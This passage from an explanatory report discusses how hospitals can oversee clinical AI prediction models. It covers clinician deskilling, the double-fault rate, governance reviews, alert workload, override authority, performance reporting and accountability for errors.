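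But the mix of patients may have changed. Suppose endoscopists find growths in 40% of higher-risk patients and 17% of the others. If the higher-risk group shrinks from half of all patients to a quarter, the detection rate falls from 28.5% to about 23% with no change in skill. Such a large shift within a few months would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop. Heavier workloads could also have contributed.

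Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully without the AI because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for a month and checking whether the detection rate recovers.

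Finding a polyp is a visual search, so the study is only indirect evidence about prediction models. Doctors who use a sepsis or survival model might lose their independent sense of how ill a patient is. That would matter because, in SUPPORT, combining the physicians' estimates with the model's worked better than using the model's alone. If physicians start to copy the model's estimates, combining the two will add little.

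Amoei and colleagues suggest that hospitals watch for this in systems that use language models by tracking the "double-fault rate", the share of cases in which clinician and model are both wrong. Suppose clinicians are wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and the model in 150. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 30 cases, and the model could correct at most about 170 of the clinicians' errors. If clinicians then begin to make the model's mistakes, both might be wrong in 90 cases, even if each still makes the same number of errors overall. Accuracy figures would not change, but the model could now correct at most 110 of the clinicians' errors.

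The same method could work for prediction models if the hospital compared treatment decisions or risk groups instead of single probabilities. The method requires clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's output.

### Many frameworks, little practice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, included 140 empirical studies out of 17,463 records from January 2015 to October 2025. Most of the evidence concerned diagnostic interpretation. Fewer studies covered screening, triage or treatment decisions, where clinicians use many prediction models. The review included both AI that informs a person's decision and AI that drafts something for a person to check and sign. These give the clinician quite different jobs, because a draft is something to correct, while a risk score leaves the clinician most of the decision to make.

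Strong and colleagues also found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. If one study reports faster work and another reports fewer missed diagnoses, a hospital can't combine them to estimate how well a clinician and a model will perform together, so it has to measure this itself after launching the model.

Few hospitals may be monitoring deployed models in an organised way. In the post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil doesn't give the review's title, authors or journal, so readers can't check which deployments it covered or what counted as a formal mechanism.

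The title of the post is also overstated. A doctor who overrides a bad alert is overseeing the model even if no committee exists, and a paper about a launch may leave out oversight arrangements made later. Twelve papers is a small sample. If one in ten such papers described formal oversight, a random sample of 12 would contain none of them about 28% of the time. The finding is a good reason for a hospital to check its own arrangements, but it doesn't prove that oversight ends when the software goes live.

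Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* examined 77 frameworks for governing AI in acute care. Most lacked real-world applicability and important parts, such as an oversight mechanism. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* included 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulation studies. The review found only one guideline, which offered limited guidance.

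### What the hospital has to supply

A hospital's support for clinicians begins before it buys a model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends that clinicians help decide whether the problem warrants a model, whether the data are reliable and whether the hospital has enough staff to keep the model running. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* recommends that a tool then run silently on the hospital's own patients, so that staff can check its performance before it influences care. Clinicians would next use it under supervision and be free to override any result. The hospital would also decide in advance when to retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool. For example, it might plan to switch off a sepsis model's alerts if fewer than one in ten are correct for two months in a row.

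According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, having a human in the loop is not enough if that person can't reliably detect errors, has no time to question the outputs or receives too many of them. A hospital can estimate how much time checking will take. For example, if a ward gets 40 alerts a day and each takes three minutes to check, its staff need two hours a day. If they don't have that time, the hospital should raise the alert threshold, mute some alerts or add staff, and accept that the first two options will miss more patients.

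Reviewing past decisions takes time as well. Suppose clinicians and a model agree in 1,800 cases a month and disagree in 200, and the hospital has time to review 200. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 disagreements. Amoei and colleagues prefer to choose cases by warning signs, and reviewing disagreements first would fit that approach. Some agreements also need review, because the clinician and the model may both be wrong, as could have happened with Hans. The hospital could review 160 disagreements and 40 randomly chosen agreements.

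**Authority to override.** Clinicians need to know what they may do without asking anyone, such as cancelling tests that an alert has triggered. In the survey described by TechTarget, 27% of clinicians said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those who knew of policies, 22% had seen one that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. Some hospitals may have had policies that their staff had never read, but these would do little to help a nurse decide whether she may stop a test.

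Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association's October 2026 framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding and concerns AI agents that perform clinical functions, but this principle is sensible and suits prediction models too, so a nurse who can't switch off a faulty score shouldn't be held accountable for its continued use.

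A useful performance report could fit on half a page. It might read, "In March the sepsis score flagged 210 patients, and 44 had sepsis. It missed 21 others. Staff overrode 60 alerts, and five of those patients had sepsis. Laboratory results did not reach the score for six hours on 12 March." From this, clinicians would know that about one alert in five is correct and that a low score on 12 March was weak evidence against sepsis.

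*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends tracking how often people override a system. That number is hard to interpret alone, because overrides may rise when the model gets worse or when tired staff stop reading its alerts, and may fall when the model improves or when staff no longer question it. Someone has to look at the individual cases to find the cause.

Staff also need to know when the model changes. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden for deciding whether a new version of a medical AI may replace the old one. The possible decisions are to approve the new version, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. Even an approved update may change how often alerts are right, so what staff learned about the old version could be out of date.

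The Scout study recommends error reporting at the point of use. For a prediction model, this could mean a button beside the score, which clinicians are more likely to use than a form they have to find after their shift. The study also recommends logging every use and reviewing a tool more closely as it reaches more people. Staff at the health system in the study had used 752 saved tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two of the tasks had completed the central review for use across the organisation. Reviewing all 752 before use would have taken a lot of work, much of it on tasks that few people used.

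Someone has to act on the reports. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring or correcting an AI system, and proposes duties that include investigating incidents, informing patients and offering them redress. In practice, a nurse who reports a failed laboratory feed should hear back from a named person within hours, and if a patient is harmed, someone should already know it is their job to tell the family.

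*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that a hospital can't leave quality monitoring to later audits or user complaints, and describes a system that combines technical checks with live feedback from clinicians. Clinicians new to a model also need feedback on their own decisions. A senior colleague could review a junior doctor's first 20 overrides with her, and a few cases where she followed the model, and ask what she would have done without it. If she can't say, she could spend a week making her own estimates with the model's scores hidden, while a colleague who can see them watches for patients she might miss.
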